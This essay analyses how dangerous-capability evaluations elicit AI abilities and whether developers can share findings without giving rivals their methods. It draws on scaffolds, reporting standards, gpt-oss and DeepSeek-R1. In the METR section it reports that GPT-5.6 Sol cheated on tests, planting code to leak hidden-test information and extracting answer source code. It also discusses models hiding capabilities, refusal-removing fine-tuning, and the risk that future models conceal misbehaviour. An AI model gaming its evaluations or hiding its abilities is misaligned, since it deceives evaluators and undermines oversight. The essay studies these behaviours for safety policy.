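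One demonstration can't teach a model to solve competition maths, so these results are good evidence that a little fine-tuning can unlock abilities a model already has without adding new ones. They apply less directly to real models. Greenblatt and colleagues say that an ordinary model may hide abilities in more complicated ways than a password, and that reward-based training may have even fewer good answers to reinforce. They add that tools, scaffolds and very large fine-tuning runs can expand what a model can do, which their experiments don't measure.

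A technique for unlocking hidden capabilities doesn't help a rival whose model has none, and recipes such as "fine-tune on a handful of good examples" are already public. But training on the scientific text in the table above took about a tenth of the original training compute and improved maths more than a 67-fold increase in training compute. That is ordinary product development, even if a developer first does it to prepare a model for a dangerous-capability test. Both kinds of training are called fine-tuning, but the amount and quality of the data matter more than the label.

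### Scaffolds that catch up with the product

GPT-6 Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 62.7% to 99.9% when ARC Prize switched to a harness with OpenAI's own context management. The settings behind the difference suggest the increase isn't proof that scaffolds make models better.

OpenAI looked into GPT-5.6 Sol's low scores on the same puzzles and found that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and summarised old messages, Sol's score on the public puzzles rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. OpenAI was using both settings in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent.

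ARC Prize's full results for Astra fit this explanation. In the standard harness, Astra's score ranged from 17.5% at the low reasoning-effort setting to 62.7% at the maximum. In the other harness, it stayed between 96.7% and 99.9% at every setting. On the puzzles Astra solved in both harnesses, it was also about 3.7 times faster in the second and used roughly half as many tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write).

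So the second harness brought the test into line with a product customers already had. TNW notes that this harness relies on documented features any outside developer can use, so OpenAI had no secret to protect. ARC Prize still has a reason to keep the standard harness, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface and tests how well a model decides for itself what to remember.

Other harnesses for the same puzzles contain something new. TNW reports that the chipmaker Nvidia built one that took Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 from 30.2% to clearing every level. This raises the question of whether such software helps with anything besides the puzzles.

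*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) tries to separate general improvements from specialised ones. Changing only the instruction about when an agent should hand back control raised the average score with both models tested. An agent built specifically for ARC-AGI-3 still scored about seven points higher with the strongest model, but cost more to run. The improved instruction might help an ordinary product a little. The specialised agent is mostly good for scoring well on ARC-AGI-3, so a developer could share it with a rival at little commercial cost.

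### Gains that shrink as models improve

In software engineering, where companies make a lot of their money from agents, the evidence that elaborate scaffolds help is weakening. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey, collects published scores for the same model in different scaffolds. GPT-4o ranged from 23.2% to 38.8%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 33.6% to 53.6%. Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%, even with the two versions combined. mini-SWE-agent, a scaffold of about 100 lines of Python, scored within a point of a far more elaborate system. These scores come from different teams, so the comparison isn't tightly controlled.

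Direct comparisons mostly show no consistent gain from a more elaborate harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) ran seven models in three harnesses and found that none led consistently. On its hard tasks, no two harnesses differed when results were averaged over the models. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) ran four models in three well-known harnesses and in mini-SWE-agent, a simpler one. In the twelve comparisons with mini-SWE-agent, the well-known harness was clearly worse in five and clearly better in none.

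Brilliantov and colleagues ran the most careful test of why this happens. They held the model, hardware and time limit fixed and added one piece of scaffolding at a time. By far the largest improvement came from letting the model read files and run its own code, instead of having it write a whole program in one reply. No later addition gave a statistically significant gain, and different search strategies performed about equally well.

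Adding more agents didn't help either. A single agent won a medal in 55.7% of competitions, compared with 33.3% for three agents that could message one another. The simple agent also matched or beat four published harnesses with every leading model tested. With a smaller model, Google's Gemma 4 31B, one of the elaborate harnesses had a higher average than the simple agent, though the uncertainty ranges overlapped.

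Their explanation is that developers now train models to work as coding agents, and this training replaces the structure that engineers used to write by hand. Astra's behaviour fits this explanation. When ARC Prize gave the model a place to run code, it wrote its own parsers, planners and search programs for each game. Chain of thought similarly began as an outside technique and later became part of training.

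*Beyond the Model* (2026) reports that, across successive DeepSeek models, a richer coding harness helped little with the weaker R1, more with V3 and V3.1, and hardly at all with V4-Pro, which scored 34.3% in the richer harness and 33.7% in the simpler one. It may be that a weak model can't use a complicated harness and a strong one doesn't need it. If this pattern is general, a leading developer's scaffold would most help a competitor somewhat behind it and do little for one at the same level.

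Starace's experiment is the main evidence on the other side. He tested five models with three scaffolds each on GAIA, a benchmark of assistant tasks such as searching the web and reading files. Changing the scaffold moved the score of Claude Opus 4.7, one of the strongest models in the test, by up to 28 points on the harder questions. Starace had registered his predictions in advance, and he had expected stronger models to be less sensitive to the scaffold.

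That figure leaves out runs that a software defect interrupted, and if those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The basic scaffold also had somewhat different tools from the other two, and Starace left the models' reasoning mode off, which could make an explicit planning step more useful. The study still shows that gains from scaffolding don't always disappear as models improve. *Harness Leverage Across Model Size* (2026) cites a comparison in which one lightweight coding model's score differed by up to 44 points between harnesses. It also cites a study that found shrinking gains on bug repair but growing gains on more open-ended work.

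*Harness Engineering* (2026) offers an untested hypothesis that could reconcile much of this. Under this hypothesis, an agent can't operate at all without a working loop and tools. A few basic components then raise its success rate quickly, and further scaffolding adds convenience and safety more than ability. This fits the coding results well and would explain the jump on ARC-AGI-3, where the standard harness lacked something basic. If it is right, the most valuable parts of a scaffold are already common knowledge.

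### Does a method work on somebody else's model?

AISI's warning that methods transfer poorly has some support. In Starace's study, a scaffold that divided the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer beat the basic loop on harder questions with Anthropic's models, but not with Google's or OpenAI's. He also notes that in METR's study of how long a task AI agents can complete, METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and did lighter work on the rest. Such tuning would be unnecessary if one good scaffold suited every model.

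Some scaffolds do carry over between models. *AutoSaddler* (2026) describes software that improves a scaffold automatically, using records of an agent's past runs. The researchers optimised scaffolds with Claude Opus 4.6 and then ran them, unchanged, with the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. On a benchmark of assistant tasks, Haiku scored 30.0% with the default scaffold, 35.6% with AutoSaddler's, and 31.4% and 30.2% with those from two competing optimisation methods. Both models come from Anthropic, so the result is weak evidence about transfer between companies.

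A finished harness may be of little use to a rival, but the rival could run the software that produced the harness on its own model and get one that fits. A procedure for finding good methods is therefore more valuable than any one method, and the argument that methods transfer poorly doesn't apply to it.

### Which methods are capability work

The findings-only rule's first assumption, that elicitation methods are capability work, is true of some methods and false of others. Fixing a harness that cuts off instructions or discards reasoning isn't capability work when the company's products already work properly. Neither is setting a rule about how many attempts count, building a scaffold specialised for one benchmark, or doing a small round of fine-tuning to recover abilities that a model is holding back. A developer might still withhold some of these methods, especially fine-tuning that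 removes refusals, because criminals could use them, but that concern would apply even if the developer had no competitors.

Methods that improve many kinds of work do make models better. They include new ways of making models reason, checkers that identify good answers without being given the correct one, large sets of high-quality training examples, and software that designs scaffolds for any model. Developers can use any of these to train the next model, and customers then benefit whether or not anyone runs another safety test.

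General-purpose scaffolds are harder to classify. They clearly made models more capable when models couldn't run their own code, and a good one may still help a developer whose models are somewhat behind. In software engineering, most recent comparisons suggest that developers of the strongest models would gain little from a rival's scaffold beyond what they could build from public tools. The case for secrecy is stronger in newer areas, where developers haven't yet trained their models to do without the scaffold.

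A developer can't always tell which methods will turn out to be valuable. Chain of thought, for example, once looked like a clever way to phrase a question. This uncertainty is a reason to hold back a new general technique for a while, but it doesn't justify holding back every bug fix and test setting.

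## Can a rival use a finding without the method behind it?

The findings-only rule also assumes that a finding is useful to a rival who never sees the method. In the invented example, Company A tells B that its model scored 61% on a test of dangerous tasks. B needs to know very little about the method to treat a result like this as a warning, but it needs a description of the test conditions to compare the two companies' models. B needs much more information to accept a low score as evidence that A's model is safe, because it has to know how hard A tried to get a higher score.

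### What a reader needs to interpret a score

B can interpret a score without having A's scaffold, but it has to know roughly what A did. At a minimum, A should describe these conditions:

- Which version of the model it tested, and whether the safeguards were on. OpenAI's gpt-oss, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download), scored zero on a set of written questions about biological threats because it refused to answer. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, report that after further training, which included teaching the model not to refuse, it beat the approximate score of human experts.
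- Which tools the model had, and what kind of scaffold.
- How many attempts counted. If a model has a one-in-ten chance on each independent attempt, it will pass 41% of the time under pass@5 and 72% under pass@12. Developers have used both rules in reports on dangerous capabilities.
- How much time or computing the model could use. Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro mentions 43 runs of 45 minutes and 16 runs of two hours on machine-learning tasks, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), a comparison by a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk. Both add up to about 32 hours, but longer runs suit longer tasks and more runs give the model more chances.
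- The form of the answers. Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, describe a virology test on which two OpenAI models, o1 and o3, both scored 59% when each question had a single correct choice. When the models had to find every correct choice, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.
- What the score would be for a person. Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. Reed and colleagues added published expert scores and found that the model beat the experts on three tests and was plausibly level with them on three more, although the experts had taken a harder version of one test.
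- What the testers did about cheating.

All of this fits in a paragraph or two and doesn't explain how to build the scaffold. A can help B further by reporting results under several conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a proposed reporting standard (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), illustrates this with a made-up model that scores 47.3% under standard conditions, 52.6% with additional scaffolding, and 63.7% with the scaffolding, a larger budget and the best of five attempts. A reader can see that the scaffold added about 5 points and the extra budget and attempts another 11, but still doesn't have the scaffold.

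Reports like this also guard against assuming that a model always scores higher with its safeguards off. McCaslin and colleagues point to an OpenAI model that did better on two chemical and biological tests with its safeguards on. They suggest that the training that stops a model refusing can also make it slightly worse at the task. If A gives only the safeguards-off score, B may therefore see the lower of the two.

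### Three time horizons for one model

METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol shows how much can depend on a rule that takes one sentence to state. METR measures a model's ability to work on its own by its 50% time horizon, the length of task it completes half the time. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) explains that this length is the time a person would need, not how long the model runs. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish the work in ten minutes.

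In June 2026, METR (2026) reported that Sol had cheated more often than any public model it had tested in its standard agent harness. By cheating, METR means exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task forbids. In one case, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests METR would use to grade it. In another, it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

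| How METR treated cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

The highest figure is about 24 times the lowest, though the model and the test runs were the same. For example, suppose a model makes ten attempts at tasks of a certain length, and succeeds honestly four times, fails three times and cheats three times. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the testers discard those attempts and 70% if cheating counts as success. The horizon is the length at which the rate crosses 50%, so it's shorter than these tasks under METR's usual rule, which counts cheating as failure, and longer under the other two. Discarding attempts also left METR with no data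 on several of the most informative long tasks, which is why the interval runs up to more than five years of full-time work.

The choice of rule also changes how Sol ranks against its competitors. At 11.3 hours, Sol is roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it*. At 270 hours, it would be far ahead of both. A rival that heard only one of these numbers could badly misjudge Sol's strength.

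METR doesn't consider any of the three numbers a robust measurement. It relied instead on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models in software and research. It therefore didn't believe that Sol could fully automate AI research, or that Sol met the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's safety framework.

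The rule for counting cheating has no commercial value, so OpenAI lost nothing when METR published it. The descriptions of the cheating may be more useful to a rival than any of the horizons, because its engineers can check whether their own tests have the same loopholes. But METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can influence how often a model cheats. To find out whether its own model is more honest than Sol, a rival would need those prompts or would have to use METR's tasks and harness.

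### What OpenAI's published ceiling rests on

A ceiling covers every feasible method, so the evidence for it consists of methods that failed to raise the score further. To judge the claim, B needs to know which methods A considered feasible, which it tried and how well it carried them out. If A keeps all of this private, B has to trust A's claim without being able to check it.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI published the closest thing to a full case for a ceiling. OpenAI was preparing to release gpt-oss, and once anyone can download a model's weights, the developer can't withdraw it or stop people from training it further. The researchers therefore tried to find out how dangerous a capable attacker could make it. They imagined someone with technical expertise, good training infrastructure and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build such a model from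 scratch. These assumptions set the limits of E, so the claim doesn't cover an attacker who can spend much more.

OpenAI's researchers trained gpt-oss further, once to stop it refusing dangerous requests and again to make it as capable as possible in biology and in cybersecurity, with access to a web browser or a command line. Under OpenAI's safety framework, a model reaches the "High" danger level in biology if it gives beginners meaningful help in making a known biological threat. The researchers mainly compared gpt-oss with OpenAI's o3, which had not reached the High level.

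In biology, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of OpenAI's tests and scored lower on the others. In cybersecurity, the extra training produced a slight gain at most, and every version scored below o3 or level with it. On simulated computer networks, all the models, including o3, scored zero unless they had hints. The researchers tried several other techniques for the cybersecurity tests, but none added more than four percentage points. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that even robust fine-tuning did not bring the larger model to the High level. The results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

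Outsiders can check only part of this work. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four further tests on the modified model. On average it did about as well as o3, a more worrying result than OpenAI's own tests gave, although o3 was still below High. These tests support the scores, but they can't show whether better training would have raised them. OpenAI described its training only at a high level, partly to avoid helping attackers, and didn't release the modified weights, so outsiders can't repeat the training exactly. But because the original gpt-oss is public, anyone with enough money and skill can try to get higher scores with their own method, which rivals can't do with a closed model.

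Wallace and colleagues list several reasons they may not have drawn out the model's full abilities. Their training data was fairly small and didn't cover every relevant skill. Their scaffolds were simple, and other researchers had improved results with more elaborate ones. They had also filtered some dangerous biological material out of the original training data, and an attacker might put it back. They estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles. An attacker might manage that when searching public code for weaknesses, but so many attempts on a live system would risk discovery.

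The limits on training apply more widely. *When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, an essay from the AI safety group Redwood Research, argues that fine-tuning on human demonstrations can fail for fairly mundane reasons. For example, a model may do better with strategies no human would use, or it may need more examples than the testers have. The password experiments above show that fine-tuning often recovers a hidden ability, but not that it always recovers the model's best performance.

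Even so, Wallace and colleagues described the kind of attacker they assumed, the kinds of technique they tried and which of those techniques failed to help. A rival can learn a good deal from this about how broad the search was, but much less about how well OpenAI's engineers carried it out. A sceptic of the ceiling would want the training data and code, which are also what a competitor would most like to have.

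### What reporting standards ask for

Two recent standards handle this conflict similarly, by separating what the public sees from what an independent body sees. STREAM, which researchers from several institutes wrote with comments from 23 outside experts, has 28 criteria for reports on tests of chemical and biological capabilities. On elicitation, a report earns partial credit for listing the methods in each test, including how the testers prompted the model, how they sampled its answers, and which tools and scaffolds it had. Full credit requires much more detail, such as the fine-tuning data, the limits on time and computing and, if possible, example prompts.

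Under the findings-only rule, a developer can meet STREAM's partial-credit standard but not its full-credit one. But McCaslin and colleagues let a developer leave out dangerous or proprietary details without losing credit if it shares them with an independent party, such as a government institute, and that party provides a statement for the report. STREAM scores reflect only the quality of the reporting, so a thorough account of a badly run test could still score well.

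Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they are meeting their obligations under its AI Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces the part on the most advanced models. Signatories promise to use at least "state-of-the-art" elicitation techniques. They must match the skills of the relevant attackers and the tools and scaffolds that customers are likely to use. Before releasing a model, they send a report to the European AI Office, which supervises the rules. The report explains how they elicited the model's abilities and includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test. They may redact only what national security law requires.

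The public gets less information than the AI Office. Under the Code (European Commission, 2025), published in July 2025, developers need to publish only a summary, and only where this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. They can remove sensitive commercial information from it. A competitor therefore sees high-level results while the AI Office sees the methods, which is close to the findings-only rule with a regulator added. But the Code also recognizes that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure between developers is efficient, subject to protection for sensitive information and to EU law.

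Keeping methods private can undermine the promise of state-of-the-art elicitation. If A keeps its best scaffold secret, B could use the best techniques it knows about and honestly believe that it has kept the promise. The AI Office might notice the difference when it reads both reports, but it has to keep A's report confidential, so it could presumably tell B that its testing was weak but not show it why.

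### How much developers disclose

The available comparisons cover models from 2025, and developers may have changed their reporting since. Reed and colleagues checked OpenAI's report on o3, Anthropic's on Claude 4 and Google's on Gemini 2.5 Pro against STREAM, partly because these reports were among the most detailed of the time. None included full details of elicitation for any test. Reed and colleagues suggest the companies may have left the details out because they might help attackers or be commercially valuable. They also found that no company stated what evidence would have changed its conclusion, which a reader would need to know to judge a ceiling.

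The Future of Life Institute compared the public reports of eight companies with the elicitation provisions of the EU Code. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google named techniques they had used, such as repeated attempts, scaffolds, tools and versions of the model without refusals. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 named several of these techniques without specifying which tests used them, so readers couldn't connect them to the scores. Reports on models from Meta, xAI, DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba mentioned no elicitation techniques. The Code is voluntary and doesn't require companies to publish everything, so this doesn't prove that those five broke it. The Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) says that the Commission could start enforcing the underlying rules only in August 2026.

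The safety frameworks used to interpret these results are also vague. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. The median for risk analysis and evaluation was 17%, and a company that matched the highest-scoring framework on every criterion in that category would still have scored only 39%. The grades measure written commitments, so a company may do better or worse in practice.

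All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining how much risk they would accept, and many thresholds depended on unmeasurable terms such as "severe". If developer A announces only that its model has crossed a threshold, its rival B may therefore not know what that means, even if B has read A's framework. B would usually learn more from the score and a sample task.

### Three uses of a finding

B needs the least supporting information when it uses a finding as a warning, because a genuine score is a lower bound on the model's capability whatever method produced it. B still needs to know what the tasks were and which version of the model A tested. It also needs some assurance that A didn't count cheating as success or let the model see the answers in training.

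B may still get misleading results when it retests its own model with its weaker scaffold. A can make this less likely by reporting how many points its elicitation added and what kind of technique added them. For example, if A reports that "the scaffold added 39 points", B knows where to look without learning the scaffold's design.

Stelling and colleagues found that several companies judge risk relative to their competitors, and warn that this could let them all weaken their standards over time. B could therefore respond badly to a warning about a dangerous ability in a rival's model, by deciding that releasing a similar model would add little risk. OpenAI used a version of this reasoning for gpt-oss, because another open-weight model already scored at or near it on most biology tests. Wallace and colleagues caution that a series of such small steps could eventually lead to a dangerous model,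 and that developers should consider absolute as well as added risk.

To compare the models, B needs to know that both companies tested them in the same way, or at least which model the differences favour. Wallace and colleagues gave extra training to gpt-oss but not to the Chinese open-weight models they compared it with. When the modified gpt-oss beat those models, the extra training might have been the only reason. But if one of them had beaten it without that training, OpenAI could reasonably have concluded that the rival model was stronger.

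If A has released its model, B may be able to test it with B's own scaffold, without A's finding or method. B needs A's help to test an unreleased model, or one with its safeguards off. A could run both companies' models on a simple public harness, or the companies could exchange scores from that harness. They would learn which model does better with modest elicitation, but not which could do better with the best elicitation.

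A rival needs the most detail about the method when the finding is that a model is safe. If A says that no feasible technique would get its model past 30%, B needs to know what A counted as feasible, how much it spent, what it tried, how much each attempt gained and what would change its mind. B should also know when the claim would stop being valid. The EU Code requires a developer to state the conditions under which its safety argument would no longer hold, and to update its report if, for example, the model gains new tools or testing methods improve substantially.

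The evidence for a finding sometimes includes details of how the developer built the model. METR concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max posed little additional risk partly because its time horizon was about 2 hours 42 minutes, and partly because there were no important changes to its architecture, its training incentives or what it could access. A rival given only the time horizon would have had only part of the evidence.

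A low score or a clean record can also be harder to interpret than a bad one. METR found it mildly reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly and that OpenAI had noticed and reported it, since this suggested that the company would also catch more serious problems. METR said it could become more worried if future models showed much less misbehaviour, because they might have learned to hide it. Readers of a finding can't tell whether this has happened without information about how the developer trains and monitors its models.

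A trusted outsider can examine the methods and vouch for the conclusion, as STREAM proposes, so that B has to judge only the outsider. METR's test of Sol shows a limit of this approach. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve its post. METR said the review was meant only to protect confidential information and didn't change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to stop METR from publishing conclusions that depended on private information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

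Under the EU Code, B could not rely on A's 30% ceiling, however convincing, instead of assessing its own model. A developer can skip parts of the safety assessment if its new model is no more capable than a "safe reference model" that has already passed. The reference model could in principle belong to another company, but the developer must have enough information about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this only if the developer built the reference model or has everything it would need to assess that model fully, including the weights.

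## Does publishing a finding give the method away?

The findings-only rule also assumes that Company A can tell B what its tests showed without telling B how to get the same result. Whether that is possible depends on how much detail A gives.

### One test at eight levels of detail

Suppose A's 61% in the invented example came after four changes to its plain test, made one at a time. Giving the model a command line raised the score from 22% to 41%, and a memory that lasts between steps raised it to 46%. A trained checker that picks the best of ten attempts brought it to 61%. Finally, A had three copies of the model criticise one another's work, and the score stayed at 61%.

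| What A tells B | What a competent rival could infer |
|---|---|
| The model crossed a 50% threshold | Some method gets a current model past 50%. B can't tell whether the model or the method is responsible. |
| It scored 61% | A is 21 points ahead of B's own 40%. |
| It scored 22% in a plain test and 61% with tools and ten attempts | The models are about equal without help, so B's scaffold is probably worse. B can match the stated conditions and see how much of the gap remains. |
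| The command line added 19 points, the memory 5, the checker 15 and the critics none | B should build a checker and can skip the critics. |
| Transcripts of the test runs | B can see the tools, the order of the steps and perhaps the prompts, and could probably rebuild much of the scaffold. |
| A written description of the scaffold | B can build its own version and needs only engineering time. |
| The scaffold's code | B can run it and find that its own model scores 58%. |
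| The data A used to train the checker | B can train a checker for its own model and use it to select training answers for the next one. |

The findings-only rule clearly allows the first two rows and forbids the last three. The third row mostly describes the test, although readers could infer from it that repeated attempts matter. Transcripts are findings because they record what the model did, but they also show much of how the scaffold works.

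The table of techniques is the hardest to classify because it contains both findings and methods. In the earlier notation, it lists scores S(m, e₁), S(m, e₂) and so on for the same model m. Each score is a finding about A's model, but the row labels name A's methods, and the differences between rows measure how well those methods work relative to each other. A could publish the gains without the names ("one technique added 15 points"), or name only a broad class of technique, but B would still learn something about where to look.

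STREAM, the reporting standard for chemical and biological tests, gives partial credit for naming the methods, which puts a report close to this row.

### What a hint is worth

A bare score contains no technique, but it can still help a rival by showing that some technique works. Suppose B's engineers have a list of n ideas for a better scaffold, and at most one of them works. Each idea costs $1 million to try, and B thinks there is a probability p that one of them works. If B tries them in random order until one succeeds, the expected cost in millions of dollars is

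p(n + 1)/2 + (1 − p)n.

Suppose also that a working idea would be worth $50 million to B.

| What B knows | Ideas left | Chance that one works | Expected cost | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing about A's tests | 20 | 20% | $18.10m | $10m |
| A's score | 20 | 90% | $11.45m | $45m |
| A's score, and eight ideas that failed for A | 12 | 90% | $7.05m | $45m |
| A's score, and that a checker made the difference | 4 | 90% | $2.65m | $45m |

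B's search isn't worth the money until A announces its score, and then it clearly is, although B still has the same 20 ideas. The further details only reduce what B spends on a search it would do anyway.

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a bare result helps a rival most when the rival didn't expect it. If B had been 90% confident from the start, A's score would have given it no new information about whether to search.

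### OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1

When OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, it published impressive results but kept most of the method private. *Learning to reason with LLMs* (OpenAI, 2024) reported that o1 ranked in the 89th percentile on competitive programming questions and placed among the top 500 students in the United States on a qualifying exam for the mathematics olympiad. It described the method only in general terms, saying that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to use its chain of thought productively and that o1 could reason at length before it answered.

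OpenAI also hid the model's raw reasoning from users and showed them a summary written by the model instead. The reasons it gave included competitive advantage, the user's experience, and the option of monitoring the reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, the software developer Simon Willison took the competitive reason to mean that OpenAI didn't want other companies to train their models on o1's reasoning.

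About four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that matched o1 on several tests. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that R1 solved 79.8% of the problems on the 2024 edition of the same mathematics exam, compared with OpenAI's figure of 79.2% for the December version of o1. DeepSeek published its training procedure and released the model's weights, so any protection that secrecy gave OpenAI's general approach lasted only a few months.

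One explanation for the speed is that DeepSeek learned from o1 what was possible and roughly which methods to try. DeepSeek credited OpenAI with being the first to improve results by lengthening a model's chain of thought. It described how to do this well as an open question, and listed three approaches that other researchers had tried: grading each step of the reasoning, reinforcement learning, and search. None of them had matched o1 in general reasoning. OpenAI's announcement named reinforcement learning, so a reader could have concluded that it deserved a much larger budget. DeepSeek also compared its model with OpenAI's published scores, partly because the December version of o1 was hard to access from mainland China.

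DeepSeek might have found the method anyway. It had already published work on reinforcement learning for reasoning, including the algorithm it used for R1. The core of the method was fairly simple. DeepSeek took a strong base model and rewarded it for reaching the right final answer and for laying out its reasoning in a set format. With no examples to imitate, the model's score on the exam rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. Another Chinese reasoning model, a preview version of QwQ, was already available and scored 50%. Several companies may have reached the idea at about the same time because it was a natural next step, or because they had all read the same announcement.

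A third explanation is that DeepSeek learned from the outputs of other companies' models. Hiding o1's reasoning made this harder, and DeepSeek's first version, R1-Zero, used no examples of reasoning at the reinforcement-learning stage. But DeepSeek first trained R1 on a few thousand long examples of reasoning. It explored several ways of collecting them, including prompting existing models, which it didn't name, for detailed answers. The text used to train the base model could also have contained other models' writing. DeepSeek's report therefore doesn't rule out this explanation, and it lacks the dates needed to distinguish between the first two.

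Another of DeepSeek's experiments shows why a company might guard its model's reasoning more closely than its training method. DeepSeek trained a different company's 32-billion-parameter model with reinforcement learning for more than 10,000 steps, after which the model solved 47.0% of the exam problems. When DeepSeek instead trained the same model to imitate examples produced with R1, it solved 72.6%. A competitor with a small model would therefore have gained more from R1's written reasoning than from an accurate description of how DeepSeek trained R1, even though the reasoning looks more like a finding.

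The o1 case is only partly comparable to elicitation. o1 was an advance in training, and OpenAI was selling the model, so anyone with access could study its answers. A rival that hears only a score for an unreleased model has no outputs to study. OpenAI also disclosed more than a score when it named reinforcement learning and long chains of thought. The case is better evidence about the third or fourth row of the first table than about the first two.

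### "We tried this and it did not help"

When A reports that three critics added nothing, it shares a finding about its model, which B needs if A claims a capability ceiling. But A also gives B information about methods, because the result saves B the effort of building three critics.

DeepSeek published and explained two such failures from its early work on R1. The first was a process reward model, a separate model that grades each step of the reasoning instead of only the final answer. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning or judge whether one was correct. The model in training also learned to exploit the grader's weaknesses, and retraining the grader took more computing resources and complicated training.

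The second was Monte Carlo tree search, which game-playing programs such as AlphaGo use to explore possible moves. DeepSeek split answers into parts and used another model to estimate which partial answers were promising. Language allows far more continuations than a board game does, and when DeepSeek limited how many the search could explore, the model could get stuck on mediocre answers. The guiding model was also hard to train well, so the system couldn't keep improving by learning from its own searches.

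These were two of the three approaches that DeepSeek had listed from earlier research. A competitor who trusted the report could have moved money away from both. The reasons for the failures are more useful than the failures alone, because they help a reader judge whether the same obstacle would arise elsewhere. For example, a company with a much better way of grading steps might decide that DeepSeek's first failure doesn't apply to it. DeepSeek warned that its failures don't prove the approaches can't work.

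In the same passages, DeepSeek also reported that a step-by-step grader is good at choosing the best of several answers, and that tree search can improve a finished model's answers if a suitable guide already exists. Both techniques disappointed as training methods but remained useful for elicitation. A developer that reported only "this did not help us" would leave out that distinction, and a rival might drop a technique that would have raised its test scores.

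Outsiders can also reconstruct a project from what its developers publish. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) presents the development of DeepSeek's R1 as a graph, with the reasons for each stage and for abandoning the two failed attempts. This was much easier than inferring the method from a score, because DeepSeek had written a full report. But it suggests that a careful account of what a developer tried, and why it abandoned some attempts, reveals much of the reasoning behind its method.

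A developer could publish only the failures that every competent team would expect. These reveal little about its methods, but they are also unlikely to convince anyone that its search was thorough.

### How much do leading developers learn from results?

People who worry about AI risk disagree about this. One proposal would have developers publish their most important internal scores, let thousands of outside researchers use unreleased models under monitoring, and allow employees to describe how the company uses AI internally. A critic replied that this would speed up competitors considerably by pointing them towards the right research, helping them raise very large investments, and letting them train on the models' outputs. The findings-only rule would mostly prevent competitors from training on the outputs, but it would not prevent the other two effects.

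The person who made the proposal once expected milestone announcements to make rivals race harder, but later came to think that rivals would race about as hard as they could regardless. On this view, secrecy mostly keeps information from the public. The Manhattan Project, for example, stayed secret from Congress but not from the Soviet Union. Another participant thought that investors and people in the industry basically know what is going on already. Without credible sources, though, everyone else can dismiss the news as hype.

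Christiano's case for sharing rests partly on a similar claim, that the people most responsible for speeding up AI are the least sensitive to published information about it. In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, he also explains that chain-of-thought prompting didn't spread widely when people first found it because few people had access to GPT-3 and the technique didn't yet work very well.

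The history of o1 complicates Christiano's claim that leaders learn little. By 2024 everyone in the field knew about chain of thought and reinforcement learning, and DeepSeek's own list shows that researchers had tried to combine them, but they lacked evidence that the combination would work at a large scale. A leading developer can know every idea on the list and still learn a lot from hearing that one of them worked. So the claim is more convincing for results that continue a trend leaders can already see than for results that surprise them.

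Surprising results are also the ones that matter most for safety. If B believes its model can manage only 40%, A's 61% might lead B to suspect that its own model is more dangerous than it thought, but also that the model could do more for customers. A can't share the safety warning without the commercial hint. The commercial value is probably smaller for some tests. A high score on questions about pathogens is of little use to B in selling software, whereas a high score on machine-learning research tasks suggests that a valuable product is within reach.

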